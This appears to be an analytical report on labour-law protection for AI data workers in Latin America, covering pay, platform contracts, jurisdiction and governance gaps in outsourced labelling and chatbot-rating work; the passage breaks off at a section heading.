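# Labour Law Across Borders for AI Data Workers in Latin America

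## Who does data work in Latin America and who controls it

Data work is paid work that produces, labels or checks data for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or that moderates content. Developers of chatbots, face recognition and self-driving cars depend on it, and they buy much of it from people in lower-income countries. In Latin America, many of these workers work from home and find their tasks through a digital labour platform, a company that uses software to allocate and manage paid work. These platforms often have their headquarters in the United States or Europe.

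Each country writes its own labour laws on wages, hours and dismissal, and its own inspectors and courts apply them. When someone in Caracas labels pictures for a company in California, Venezuela is the host state, where the worker does the work, and the United States is the home state, where the platform or its customer is based. The host state often cannot enforce its laws against the company that sets the terms, and the home state rarely protects workers abroad. Knowing who the workers are and who decides their pay and conditions makes it easier to judge how much of this gap comes from the law and how much from government inaction.

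The sociologist Antonio Casilli told a Spanish labour ministry panel that Argentina, Venezuela, Colombia and Brazil produce data for US and European firms, particularly Spanish ones because of the shared language (Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, *Hearing Report*, 2025). Nobody has a reliable count of the people involved. The nearest figure comes from *Mujeres en la economía de plataformas* (2026), a study by the Ibero-American General Secretariat (SEGIB), an intergovernmental body, with two UN agencies. According to its summary, 8.3 million people, or 2.5% of the economically active population, work on web-based platforms, whose tasks can be done online from anywhere. That total includes translators, designers and programmers as well as data workers.

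### What the work consists of

Labelling images is the classic task. In *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) describe a worker who opens a photograph of a face and assigns every pixel to an object such as hair or lips. A model trained on enough of these pictures learns to find the same features in new ones. Volume matters more than difficulty in this work. More than 50,000 people tagged the 14 million images in ImageNet, the database that set off the deep-learning boom in the early 2010s. Other tasks are as small as reading one sentence into a microphone.

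Work on chatbots is more demanding. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, follows an unemployed writer under the pseudonym Katya who took a job with Mercor, a US company that sells training data. She wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of criteria for judging other answers. A task took hours, and another worker then reviewed it. In a later project she judged conversations between a chatbot and real users, checking whether the chatbot had followed instructions and used the right tone. European workers on the platform Outlier do similar work, scoring a chatbot's replies to real queries, according to La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* (2026), which reports on a study of 35 of them.

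Human work continues after a product goes on sale. Some workers check whether a voice assistant understood its users, and others step in where the software fails. Content moderators remove illegal or abusive material.

### Platforms, vendors and outsourcing firms

An AI developer can buy this labour in several ways, and the choice decides who stands closest to the worker.

The cheapest arrangement is an open web-based platform modelled on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A client posts thousands of small tasks, eligible workers pick them up, and the client pays per task. On paper, the client and the worker are independent businesses trading with each other. Most data workers in lower-income countries enter the market through platforms like this, according to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), while call centres, start-ups and other firms recruit the rest. Latin Americans use platforms such as Microworkers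 and Clickworker.

Developers who want closer control hire a vendor, such as Mercor, to assemble a workforce for one client's project. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. One worker, Katya, had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software before she could start. She then joined a chat channel where several hundred people were already at work. Managers referred only to "the client" and never told her whose AI she was training. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later.

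A client can also own part of its vendor. El País' *Los trabajadores europeos que entrenan las IA* (2026) reports that Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which owns Outlier, in June 2025. Before the purchase, Outlier had also helped train models for OpenAI and Google.

Local outsourcing firms with their own offices and employees also do data work. Tubaro and colleagues draw on earlier fieldwork at one such firm in Argentina, which hires people from poor backgrounds to annotate images for foreign AI producers. The firm provides the workplace and manages the annotators directly, but the foreign client dictates the categories. Annotators have little room to question these categories, even when their objections would improve the data.

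An employment contract does bring some security. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) compared France, Madagascar and Venezuela and found that Malagasy employees of outsourcing firms had steadier pay than platform workers, and colleagues to learn from. But these employees also had short contracts, late payments and wages that lagged behind inflation, because their employers were small firms competing for foreign orders. The researchers conclude that data workers are badly off chiefly because they work outside the rich companies that use their work, whatever their legal status. The evidence for this is thinner in Latin America, where it rests largely on the one Argentine organisation, but the mechanism does not depend on the country. The lead firm, the company at the top of the chain that sets price, quality and deadlines, can put pressure on an employer as easily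 as on a freelancer.

### One task and its payment

A developer of face recognition software that needs portraits of many different people can order them from an international platform, which can open the task to everyone or only to workers in certain countries. A Venezuelan worker might then take the photographs and upload them. Workers interviewed for *Where does AI come from?* earned US$3 to US$5 for a set of selfies and worried about what would happen to the images afterwards.

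Workers wait longer for their pay than for the images they work on. Completed work can be refused and may then go unpaid. According to SEGIB, the platform alone decides how often it pays and whether the money passes through an account that it controls. About three quarters of the region's web-based workers are paid through an online service such as PayPal. Venezuelan workers must then exchange dollars for local currency through formal companies, individual brokers or the black market, and they bear the fees and risk at each step. Argentine workers have relied on virtual wallets and cryptocurrency because the dollar sold for much more on the parallel market than at the official rate, on average 98% more in 2022.

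The platform controls much more than the price of this worker's labour. During the researchers' interviews, one platform limited Venezuelans to 10% of the tasks in its international projects, partly to keep the pool of workers diverse and partly because of complaints about quality. The researchers blamed the quality problems on power cuts, slow connections and old computers. Workers who wrote scripts to get round the quota, or disguised their location, risked losing their accounts and any money in them.

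In one longer chain, a worker in France had a low-paid job checking how well a voice assistant understood its users. The work was for a US technology company, through a Chinese platform. The platform advertised the job on a Japanese website, a Spanish subcontractor did the recruiting, and a contractor in Italy handled day-to-day management. The researchers found similar layers of intermediaries in Venezuela, though mostly for payments.

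### The workers in Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela

The study of Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela by Tubaro and colleagues gives the most detailed picture of the workers. The researchers offered a questionnaire of more than 100 questions as a paid task to users of Microworkers and, in Argentina and Venezuela, also to users of Clickworker. They then held longer interviews with 15 Argentines and 22 Venezuelans. In Brazil, they held 15 exploratory interviews before the survey.

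| | Argentina | Brazil | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 220 | 477 | 214 |
| Years | 2021–22 | 2023 | 2021–22 |
| University degree | 41% | 43% | 63% |
| Women | 30% | 64% | 36% |
| Salaried employees | 31% | 29% | 19% |
| Data work is the main income | 31% | 34% | 75% |
| More than 20 tasks a month | 19% | 11% | 51% |
| Average monthly earnings from data work | US$83 | US$112 | US$70 |
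| Earnings go on necessities | 20% | 34% | 68% |

These workers are well educated, but the work seldom requires their education. Their reasons for doing it differ by country. In Argentina, inflation had reduced the value of wages, and young men with some financial knowledge used data work to get dollars, which more than half of them saved. In Venezuela, where shop prices could change daily, people did it for a living. Venezuelan engineers and computer scientists got up early to match their clients' office hours, and some solved captchas, the puzzles that websites use to screen out bots, for US$0.50 to US$1.50 per thousand.

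Brazil had the more stable economy, and data work there attracted people with fewer options. Close to two in five respondents were unemployed, outside the labour force or in informal work, which lacks the registration and protections of a formal job. Nearly two thirds of the women were raising children. Half of all respondents had held at least two informal jobs in their lives.

Data work is informal in different ways in each country. Argentine workers needed informal currency dealers to make the work pay, and did not declare the dollars to the tax authorities. Venezuelans learned the trade from relatives, neighbours and Telegram groups. In Brazil, where 39% of the workforce is informal, data work continued a pattern that long predates platforms. Informality complicates any legal remedy because workers whose income appears in no official register are hard for inspectors to find and may have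 reasons not to come forward.

Tubaro and colleagues do not claim their samples are representative, since nobody knows the full population. Their method also left out employees of outsourcing firms, and the questionnaires predate much of the current demand for professionals who write and grade chatbot answers.

### What it pays, and who the clients are

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, surveyed a wider group of more than a thousand workers on web-based platforms in 21 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean. The survey, published in 2025, reports a median income of US$2.57 an hour and a mean of US$5.48, which is higher because a few high earners pull it up. Using the same data, SEGIB found that 27% of respondents earned less than a dollar an hour and only about a quarter earned more than five dollars.

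Data workers probably fall towards the bottom of that range, because the sample mixes them with programmers and designers. Median earnings were US$20 a week for women who used only microtask platforms, which carry most small labelling jobs, and US$50 for women who used only freelance platforms. Four fifths of respondents lived in Brazil, Chile, Mexico or Colombia, and SEGIB advises readers to treat the results as a case study.

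The ILO reports that over 53% of respondents work for clients in another country, and that 90% of those who know where their client is place it outside the region, mainly in the United States and Canada. SEGIB's more exact breakdown applies the 90% to respondents with a foreign client, which means a little under half of the whole sample works for clients outside the region. Another 33% have clients in their own country, and 14% could not say where their clients are, which makes it hard for them to work out whom to sue, or where.

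Some data work stays within one country. Grohmann (2025), in *Labor-atories of Digital Economies*, describes Brazilian click farms, platforms that pay people to like and follow social media accounts. They operate entirely in Portuguese and recruit in small and medium-sized cities, and most of the workers are women. Tubaro and colleagues count this as data work because the clicks also feed recommendation algorithms. When both the platform and the client are Brazilian, the obstacles a worker faces are domestic.

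Advertised pay in 2026 looks much higher. On 5 December, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), a job board run by AITraining.jobs, listed 4,968 openings with a median advertised rate of US$50 an hour. Only 18% of them were open to applicants worldwide. An advertised rate also leaves out how many hours a worker will get, which was Katya's problem. These figures describe the top of the market, where developers look for lawyers, doctors and programmers, and can't be used to estimate what a labeller in Maracaibo or Recife takes home. Workers' location also affected their earnings before this boom. Tubaro and colleagues cite a 2018 ILO study in which hourly earnings on the same platforms averaged US$4.70 in North America and US$1.33 in Africa, partly because lead firms reserved the better tasks for certain countries.

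Defenders of the industry can fairly argue that data workers' pay should be compared with local wages, not with wages in San Francisco. In Venezuela, the average wage was US$138 a month, too little to buy a basic basket of food, and Tubaro and colleagues accept that even the smallest tasks compare well with local pay. Respondents in Brazil earned US$112 a month for about 15 and a half hours a week, or roughly US$1.70 an hour, compared with about US$1.30 an hour for a 44-hour week at the minimum wage. In the ILO data, 17% of women and 21% of men said they did platform work because it paid better than the other jobs open to them, and 96% of the women wanted more of it.

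The case is weaker for monthly earnings. Argentine respondents averaged US$83 a month from data work, when the legal minimum wage was US$174 and registered employees earned US$614. Even Venezuelans, who did the most tasks, averaged about half the local wage. Workers cannot just put in more hours, because the tasks run out, which was the most common reason women in the ILO survey gave for not working more. The hourly rate also falls short of the minimum wage in richer countries of the region. Chile's legal minimum is about US$3.20 an hour, according to Fairwork (2026), a research project that rates platforms. The median in the ILO's sample, a fifth of which was Chilean, was US$2.57. Around 40% of the sample had no health or social security coverage, which a formal job would normally provide.

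The work can pay more per hour than local jobs, especially where the currency has collapsed, but it seldom replaces a job. These findings don't determine what protection the workers should have, since governments regulate factories even where they offer the best jobs in town. Lawmakers still need to be careful, because a rule that drives clients to another country would deprive these workers of income that many of them use for food.

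### Employment status and the powers of the state

Whether labour law applies to a worker depends first on employment status. An employee works under someone else's direction for a wage and normally has legal rights such as a minimum wage, paid leave and protection against unfair dismissal. A self-employed person sells services on their own account, bears the risk of having no work, and lacks most of those rights.

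Platforms generally treat their workers as self-employed, which lawyers call misclassification when the relationship is in fact employment. Data work is hard to classify. Workers choose their own hours, often while holding another job, which looks like self-employment. But they also follow instructions they cannot negotiate, someone else sets their pay, and software sometimes monitors them.

Even a clear answer on status helps only if some state can act on it. International lawyers call this capacity jurisdiction and divide it into three powers.

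Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to make rules. Brazil's Congress, for example, can pass a law that covers everyone who does platform work in Brazil, even if the platform has no office there. International law gives states considerable freedom to make such rules as long as they have a real link to what they regulate, and work done on a state's territory is a strong link.

Adjudicative jurisdiction is a court's power to hear a case. If a Brazilian chatbot rater sues a California company in a São Paulo labour court, the court must decide whether it can hear the claim. The company may argue that the contract requires disputes to be resolved elsewhere.

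Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to compel compliance, such as by entering premises, demanding records, collecting a fine or seizing money. A state may exercise it only on its own territory, unless another state consents. This is the power that states most often lack when data workers need it. The São Paulo court might hold that the rater was an employee and order the company to pay years of back wages. But if the company has no office, staff or bank account in Brazil, the court's officers have nothing to seize, and the rater needs the help of a court in the United States.

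How a developer buys data work therefore affects which state can enforce labour law. An outsourcing firm in Argentina has premises that a labour inspector can visit, a payroll to examine and assets that the state can seize, but the foreign client that set the price has none of these there. An open platform may have nothing in Argentina except its users.

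## Crane and colleagues' analysis of governance gaps

A state can enforce labour law only on its own territory, but this limit may not fully explain why data workers have so little protection, because workers also go unprotected where the employer, the buyer and the police are all in the same country. A governance gap is a space in which neither public nor private rules effectively protect workers. In *Governance gaps in eradicating forced labor*, Crane, LeBaron and colleagues studied forced labour on British farms and building sites that British inspectors could have visited at any time. They suggest that some gaps in rich countries come from political decisions, not from an inability to govern.

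Crane and colleagues' article appeared online in 2017 and in print in 2019. It examines forced labour inside one rich country and does not cover AI, platforms, Latin America or which country's courts can hear a case. It can still give researchers of data work a way to map who supplies labour to whom and an alternative to the usual explanation of why protection fails.

### The usual explanation: companies outgrow states

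The usual explanation owes much to John Ruggie, a political scientist who served as the UN Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights. In *Protect, Respect and Remedy*, Ruggie (2008) traced corporate abuses to the "governance gaps created by globalization", arguing that companies had come to operate on a scale that societies could no longer manage.

Crane and colleagues attribute much of the governance gap to ordinary company law. The law treats a parent company and its subsidiary as separate legal persons, so the parent is generally not liable for the subsidiary's wrongs, even when it owns every share. It also treats buying from an outside supplier as a deal between unrelated parties, even when that supplier is the only source. Meanwhile, more than 2,500 bilateral investment treaties had given foreign investors the right to take host states to arbitration, sometimes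 over new social standards that applied equally to local firms.

Scholars of the ILO describe a similar mismatch. In *The ILO's Governance of Forced Labour*, a book chapter, the labour law scholar Judy Fudge writes that ILO conventions bind states, not companies, and take effect only once a state has ratified them and written them into its own law. Most cover only the relationship between employer and employee, which leaves out a client further up the chain. While head of the ILO, Guy Ryder said it made "less and less sense" to supervise standards country by country when supply chains cut across countries. Companies can also choose the country whose rules suit them, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. Fudge (2026), introducing *Corporate Accountability and Forced Labour in Value Chains*, still defines the governance gap as a mismatch between the scale of multinationals' production chains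 and what nation states can manage.

Ruggie attributed the gap to states' reluctance as well as their weakness. Some developing countries lack the institutions to enforce their laws against foreign firms even when they want to, while others hold back because they are competing for investment. Home states also hesitate, because they are unsure how far they may regulate conduct abroad or worry that their companies will lose business or move their headquarters. In 2008 experts disagreed about whether international law requires home states to prevent abuses overseas. There was more agreement that it allows them to, as long as they have a recognised basis for jurisdiction and act reasonably.

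Crane and colleagues test this argument on the harder case of work that cannot move, such as growing leeks in Lincolnshire. Fear of losing investment is a weak excuse for neglecting such work.

### The value-chain framework

Crane and colleagues begin with the global value chain framework, which the sociologist Gary Gereffi and others developed to study industries that span many countries. A value chain is the sequence of firms and workers that turns inputs into a finished product or service. The framework has four components.

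Structure means the stages of production and the firms at each stage. Earlier studies, including one comparing India and Brazil, had found forced labour mostly in heavily outsourced parts of long chains, especially where suppliers subcontracted informally. Geography means where each stage takes place. In the standard picture, poor countries supply cheap labour and raw materials while rich ones do research and design. Companies in rich countries keep most of the value, which leaves suppliers and workers under pressure.

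In this framework, governance means the power to decide how money, materials and people move through the chain. Arrangements range from a market purchase to a hierarchy, in which the buyer owns the supplier. Three types in between differ in how closely buyer and supplier are tied. Data work covers much of this range. An open microtask platform is close to a market, while Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI was a step towards hierarchy. The last component, institutional context, covers the laws, politics and economic conditions around the chain, including poverty, corruption and the amount of labour inspection.

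Researchers had mostly used the framework to study goods that poor countries make for rich ones. Crane and colleagues asked how well its predictions held when production and consumption took place in the same country.

### Forced labour in three British industries

Crane and colleagues used the ILO's 1930 definition of forced labour as work that someone does under threat of a penalty and has not offered to do voluntarily. To keep the evidence clear, they counted only cases with both involuntary work and coercion. In one British prosecution, the victims had received as little as £5 a day for hard labour and suffered violent punishment.

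The three industries differed in structure. In food, four retailers held 75% of the market. Construction had about 250,000 firms, 90% of them with fewer than ten workers, and roughly 400,000 people in bogus self-employment. Organised criminal groups controlled cannabis growing, which was illegal.

In 2013 Crane and colleagues interviewed 28 experts in person and five by phone, among them social auditors, police officers, barristers, trade unionists and company executives. They compared these accounts with 202 documents (62 from the courts, the rest reports, academic studies and newspaper articles) and then discussed the results with eight specialists. The interviewees knew the industries well, but they were not a random sample, and the accounts of victims of forced labour came only through documents and third parties. The researchers also examined audit firms' records on forced labour but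 were asked not to publish them, so readers cannot check them. They describe their findings as specific to the UK.

### A chain of products and a chain of labour

Crane and colleagues' main finding is that a product and the labour behind it can have different supply chains. A product supply chain consists of the stages between raw material and finished good. A labour supply chain is the series of employment relationships that brings a worker to the job. It often includes intermediaries, such as recruiters, agencies and gangmasters, who supply workers to farms and other businesses.

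One of the two chains can be short while the other is long. In Kent, a licensed gangmaster used violence to control 30 workers he supplied to a large egg processor. The processor supplied eggs directly to Tesco, Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and McDonald's, so the product chain between them had only one step.

Labour chains could run to five or six tiers. A social auditor gave the example of a farm that needs 20 people for an urgent harvest. The first agent has five workers and phones a second agent, who has three and can find another eight through a friend. By the time the workers reach the field, the farmer may not know who recruited them, and they may be gone within days. In construction, one interviewee said most forced labour occurred among fourth- and fifth-tier subcontractors, small firms that needed people immediately and could cut little except wages.

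Unlike in the standard picture, the food and buildings stayed in Britain, while many of the workers had come from abroad. Crane and colleagues therefore looked to immigration rules for the source of the workers' vulnerability. Between 2007 and 2014, Romanians and Bulgarians could enter the UK freely but faced restrictions on work and benefits, which made it easier for employers to exploit them. In one distribution warehouse, a middleman took the wages of a group of Romanian women who had been led to believe they were in the country illegally.

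### A patchwork of rules, and audits that miss abuse

Britain had several measures against forced labour, but they did not fit together well. Police could prosecute it as a separate crime from 2009, a public body licensed labour suppliers in the food industry, and large companies paid social auditors to inspect working conditions.

Police in low-wage workplaces concentrated on immigration status. An official who dealt with trafficking cases described people who were arrested in cannabis houses, went through solicitors, prosecutors and a judge, and were sent to prison before anyone recognised them as possible victims. The Gangmasters Licensing Authority had improved standards, but its powers covered only farming, food processing and a few related trades. Some agencies set up separate divisions so that losing a food licence would not end their business, and they could move their workers into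 construction, where they needed no licence.

Private audits also missed some workers. Auditors generally followed the product chain, so they visited the farm and asked to see its books. If the farmer used an agency that did not appear in the books, the auditor had no way of finding its workers. One auditor said this happened often. Farms that sold to wholesale markets instead of supermarkets might not be audited at all.

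Auditors also had reasons not to look too closely. They reported to the companies that paid them, not to the authorities, and one told the researchers that going to the authorities without real evidence of a crime would put an auditor out of business. In Lincolnshire, police found 60 migrants in forced labour harvesting leeks for a labour supplier that had recently passed two audits by its customer. The supplier had also passed an audit by the licensing authority, so the case is evidence against public inspection as well as private auditing. Crane and colleagues cite a wider study of 44,383 audits in 47 countries, which suggests that auditors' competence and financial conflicts of interest may affect the violations they record.

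The UK passed its Modern Slavery Act in 2015, after Crane and colleagues had done their fieldwork. They doubted that the Act would help much, because it relied on existing private checks and did little to coordinate labour and immigration enforcement. Fudge reports that a parliamentary review in 2024 reached a similar conclusion, finding the legislation too limited to have much practical effect.

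LeBaron later argued, in *Twenty-Five More Years of CSR?* (2026), that new laws on corporate supply chains often strengthen the private industry behind voluntary corporate programmes, which many campaigners hoped the laws would replace. Companies respond to the laws by buying more audits, certificates and risk assessments. Amazon, for instance, reported under the UK act that it had expanded its supplier audits, and US customs guidance recommends audits to importers who want to avoid or lift a ban on their goods. An audit can give a company evidence that it has managed a risk, even if the company has not changed the prices and deadlines that caused it. Auditors seldom answer for their mistakes, and LeBaron knew of several lawsuits against audit firms but none that had ended in a finding of liability.

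Company statements and guidance documents can show that firms use audits to comply with these laws, but not how much of the audit industry's growth the laws caused. LeBaron acknowledges that commercial secrecy makes the industry's size hard to measure. The laws have also helped some workers. Fudge's collection includes truck drivers who used Germany's supply-chain law in 2023 to recover unpaid wages. Still, LeBaron's argument is a reason to ask whether any new duty on AI developers would change what they pay for labelling or only add an auditor to the chain.

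### How far politics explains the gap

Crane and colleagues conclude that many gaps in developed countries "may be a matter of politics rather than capability deficit". They have good evidence that Britain did not lack capability, but weaker evidence that politics was the cause. The British state raided farms, licensed agencies and prosecuted employers. Parliament could have extended licensing to construction without any other country's agreement. It had also made the immigration rules that left some workers exposed, and it could change them.

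Crane and colleagues have less evidence about motive. They interviewed people who dealt with forced labour, not the ministers who set the rules, and several interviewees blamed the shortage of prosecutions on institutional constraints. An enforcement body can have ample legal powers and still lack staff or information. A government chooses how much to fund its inspectors, but underfunding them is different from deliberately keeping workers weak, and the interviews cannot show which was more common.

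### The two chains in data work

Several researchers have applied value-chain analysis to data work. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that scholars first saw misclassification as the main problem, and that a value-chain approach explains why conditions are also poor at conventional outsourcing firms. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) follows the work from African workers through outsourcing companies to technology firms, mostly in North America. The Aapti Institute wrote *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026) for GIZ, the German development agency. The report describes a "governance gap" in which AI companies use layers of subcontractors to distance themselves from workers. The institute held its consultations in Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia.

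Crane and colleagues' concept of a separate labour chain can add to this work, though their evidence does not cover data labelling, so applying it there is an inference. Suppose a Californian company building software to detect pedestrians orders outlines of every person in 50,000 street photographs, and a worker in Recife draws some of them.

| Participant | Part in the product chain | Part in the labour chain |
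|---|---|---|
| Developer in California | Supplies the photographs and instructions, then trains its model on the results | Sets the budget and deadline, and may choose which countries can take part |
| US platform | Splits the order into small tasks, then checks and combines the answers | Opens and closes workers' accounts, sets the rate and pays |
| Subcontractor in a third country | None | Recruits and supervises workers |
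| Worker in Recife | Outlines the pedestrians | Supplies the hours |
| Payment service | None | Passes on the money and takes a fee |

In the product chain, files go from the developer to the platform to the worker and back. The labour chain also includes a subcontractor and a payment service, neither of which handles the photographs, so a developer who checked only the route of its data would miss them both. The voice-assistant worker in France had a labour chain of this kind.

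Real arrangements in Latin America are often hard to trace. Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable* describes Brazilians who did fact-checking for Meta through Appen, a data-work company. A British farm worker could at least see whose field it was, but data workers can have as much trouble identifying the companies above them in the chain as clients have identifying the workers below. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* mentions Kenyan labellers on the platform Remotasks who did not know that it belonged to Scale AI.

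Data work reverses the geography of the British case, because the worker in Recife stays home while the photographs cross the border in both directions. Tubaro and colleagues found Venezuelans working for Russian clients, whom no US or European labour law would reach.

An AI developer has power over data workers it doesn't employ because it can take its orders elsewhere. Google ended its contract with Appen after data workers in the United States asked for a raise from $10 to $14 an hour, according to Tech Policy Press. Workers in poorer countries have even less bargaining power. Tubaro and colleagues found the widest power gap between workers and clients in Venezuela, where contracts were unstable and intense competition pushed down pay.

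The British licensing scheme shows the risk of regulating only some sectors. If a country regulated delivery and passenger transport platforms but not web-based ones, it would leave out data workers, just as the British scheme left out building workers. Data work can also move between countries more easily than an agency can move from supplying farm workers to supplying builders. GIZ describes how content moderators in Kenya organised for better conditions and Meta's moderation work moved to Ghana, which left more than 180 workers without recourse.

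The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found rules or policies on labour protection and AI in only 39 countries, or 29%. Coverage was 78% in Europe and lowest in the regions more exposed to outsourced AI work. The index does not measure whether these frameworks work, and a country without one may still have a general labour code that applies. Even so, the results suggest that few governments have turned their attention to the problem.

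### Where the comparison breaks down

Most data work is not forced labour. Many of the Latin Americans in the surveys wanted more work. Poverty narrows their choices, but nobody threatens them with a penalty for logging off. A platform that closes an account and keeps the balance can do serious harm, but it does not compel anyone to work.

Forced labour was a crime in Britain, so the gap there was in finding and punishing it. For data workers, the gap can arise before enforcement, in whom the law covers. An auditor who traced every worker on a labelling project might find nothing illegal to report if the law treated them all as self-employed. The closest British parallel is probably the 400,000 bogus self-employed workers in construction, not the migrants in the leek field.

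Platforms also keep better records than British gangmasters, who could hide workers because nobody wrote their names down. A platform has to record who did which task, when and for how much in order to pay them. These records are imperfect because some workers disguise their location, but they are far better than what the auditor on the farm had. However, the company holds them, often in another country, and a Brazilian inspector may have no power to make it hand them over.

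The most important difference is that British authorities could act against nearly everyone in the supply chains that Crane and colleagues studied. When someone works remotely for a company abroad, the worker's country often has no company on its territory to compel, so the governance gap is not entirely a matter of political will.

Some of the governance gap still looks political. Brazil has the legal power to regulate its domestic click farms, and Argentina its local outsourcing firms, just as Britain did with its gangmasters. Governments can also widen the gap themselves. In Kenya, according to GIZ, a court allowed content moderators to pursue a case against Meta, but a 2024 law then shielded technology platforms from liability for their subcontractors' working conditions.

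Crane and colleagues' argument may apply most strongly to the home states. They were writing about a rich country with working courts and inspectors, a description that fits the United States and the members of the European Union much better than Venezuela. A US agency can demand records from a California company and collect fines from it. US lawmakers decide whether that agency has any duty towards a worker in Recife, and Ruggie had already listed the reasons they might prefer not to create one.

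## How contracts and subcontracting decide who is answerable

A data worker who wants help from a state must first name the party with a legal obligation to them, whether an employer or a client who hasn't paid. The platform usually narrows the choice in advance, because it writes the contract and the worker accepts it with a click. Courts can overrule some of these terms, but few small claims reach a judge.

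Latin Americans work under all three sets of terms compared below. Toloka (2026), an Amsterdam company whose sites include Mindrift, has the most detailed terms. The *Participation Agreement* governs Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pioneered microtasks and closed to new customers on 30 July 2026 but still serves existing ones. The third platform, Outlier, has *Community Guidelines* that set rules of conduct for all of Scale AI's worker platforms, including Remotasks. The table relies on a second-hand summary of Outlier's terms of service in *Is Outlier AI a Scam?* (Martisiute, 2026), a review on the blog of a company that sells privacy services.

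| | Toloka | Outlier | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 9 January 2026 | Guidelines undated; summary of terms 18 August 2026 | Undated; copy from July 2026 |
| Company | Toloka AI BV, Netherlands | Scale AI, Inc. and affiliates, United States | Amazon Mechanical Turk, Inc., United States |
| Employment status | Independent contractor | Independent contractor | Independent contractor |
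| Disputes and group claims | Outside the US: Dutch law, Amsterdam courts, no ban on group claims. In the US: individual arbitration, group claims banned | In the US: individual arbitration, group claims banned | Amazon takes no responsibility for disputes between workers and clients |
| Refusing pay | Toloka or the client may reject work that misses the specification and is unusable | Pays only after checking the work | Client may reject work for "good cause" |
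| Freezing or closing an account | Toloka may close it for a breach, a perceived risk, a year's inactivity or its own convenience | May hold back pay during an investigation and close the account without notice | Amazon may limit access to funds while a dispute is open |

Even the company behind a platform can be hard to identify. A version of Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023) updated in July 2024 named Smart Ecosystem, Inc. and a Philippine affiliate as the companies behind the platform. The newer wording of Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* lists Scale AI, Inc. first and Smart Ecosystem as an affiliate.

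### A claim for sixty dollars

Suppose a student in Medellín labels images through Toloka for US$60, and the client rejects the whole batch. By accepting Toloka's terms, she has declared that she runs an independent business and has no right to a salary, overtime or paid leave. If a court took that declaration at face value, she could claim at most the price of the task.

Toloka owes her that price only if it or the client accepts the work. The two companies decide, in good faith, whether the labels are usable, and she is owed part of the price if only part of the batch is usable. She has seven days to object through the website, and Toloka then has 14 days to consider the objection or pass it to the client. Nobody independent of the two companies reviews the objection. If every step took the full time that Toloka allows or aims for, including a week for the first review and 30 days to pay,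 she would wait 58 days for her money.

The client may benefit from the labels in the meantime. The worker's rights in the work pass to Toloka or the client as soon as she creates it, and a rejection does not return them. Mechanical Turk has a similar rule. *Lost in a Crowd* (2025), Cherry's report for ILAW, a network of workers' lawyers, criticises that rule for giving clients a reason to reject good work. Workers on Mechanical Turk complain of "mass denials", in which a company releases thousands of tasks and then refuses to pay for them.

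If the objection fails, the student can sue in Amsterdam under Dutch law. The only official version of the terms she would rely on is in English, and a lawyer's first letter could cost more than she is owed. She may also struggle to prove her case. Toloka treats the instructions for each task as confidential for five years after she leaves, except when public agencies lawfully ask for them. Outlier forbids workers to keep records of project material outside its systems or store it on their own devices. Martisiute sensibly advises Outlier workers to take screenshots of finished tasks and promised rates, but a screenshot that showed the task itself could break the rules.

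She could also lose future work. Toloka can close her account for convenience, with notice only where the law requires it. In that case it promises to pay "undisputed" sums for accepted tasks, which doesn't cover her US$60 because that sum is disputed and the task was not accepted. Workers can also lose access because of where they live. Outlier excludes Cuba, and Toloka keeps a list of restricted countries that it can change at any time.

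Each of these terms has a plausible purpose. Clients need to reject careless work, and confidentiality protects unreleased products. But together they make it rational for the student to give up even a valid claim, because the sum is small, only a distant court can enforce payment, she may not be allowed to keep her evidence, and her opponent controls her next job.

Nobody knows how many workers are in her position. Mushro (2025), in *From Double to Triple Burden*, surveyed 30 annotators from the region, and half reported being paid only sometimes or infrequently. The sample is tiny and self-selected, and Mushro is affiliated with Sapien AI, a labelling company. The survey can't establish a rate of non-payment, but it suggests that the problem is more than a few isolated mistakes.

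### Bans on group claims

Small claims become worth bringing when workers combine them. A thousand workers who are each owed US$60 have a claim for US$60,000, enough to interest a lawyer. In 2012 Christopher Otey, a worker in Oregon, sued the platform Crowdflower on behalf of himself and others, alleging that it paid an average of two to three dollars an hour. Cherry reports that a federal court let the case go forward as a collective action and that Crowdflower settled for US$585,507, which went to workers who had earned less than the minimum wage and to their lawyers' fees.

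Many US platforms now rule out such cases in advance. They require workers to resolve disputes through arbitration, a private hearing that ends in a binding decision, and to waive the right to bring claims as a group. The *Terms of Service* (2026) of OpenTrain AI, a marketplace for AI training work, include both requirements but let workers opt out of arbitration where the law permits. HumanSignal, a US labelling company, also requires its contractors to arbitrate individually, with limited exceptions.

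Toloka's waiver covers disputes over employment status and the minimum wage, which are questions a whole workforce has in common. Workers also may not merge their separate arbitrations. If a court struck down the arbitration clause, a second waiver would still bar them from suing as a group, where the law allowed such a waiver.

All of this applies only to workers in the United States, so the student in Medellín has waived nothing. On paper she is freer than an American worker to join a group claim, but she has to go to Amsterdam for a hearing. The American gets one in or near the city where they last worked, and Toloka pays the arbitrator's fees where the law requires it. She would also have to find the other rejected workers, who may live on several continents and must keep the client's identity confidential. Distance and secrecy therefore matter more for Latin Americans on Toloka than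 any ban on group claims.

Workers on Mechanical Turk can get round this without going to court. They rate clients and report those who do not pay on Turkopticon, a site created by the researchers Lilly Irani and M. Six Silberman. This depends on workers knowing who the client is. Outlier's rules forbid anyone to disclose a customer's identity, so workers who did the same there would risk their accounts.

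### The developer's separate contract

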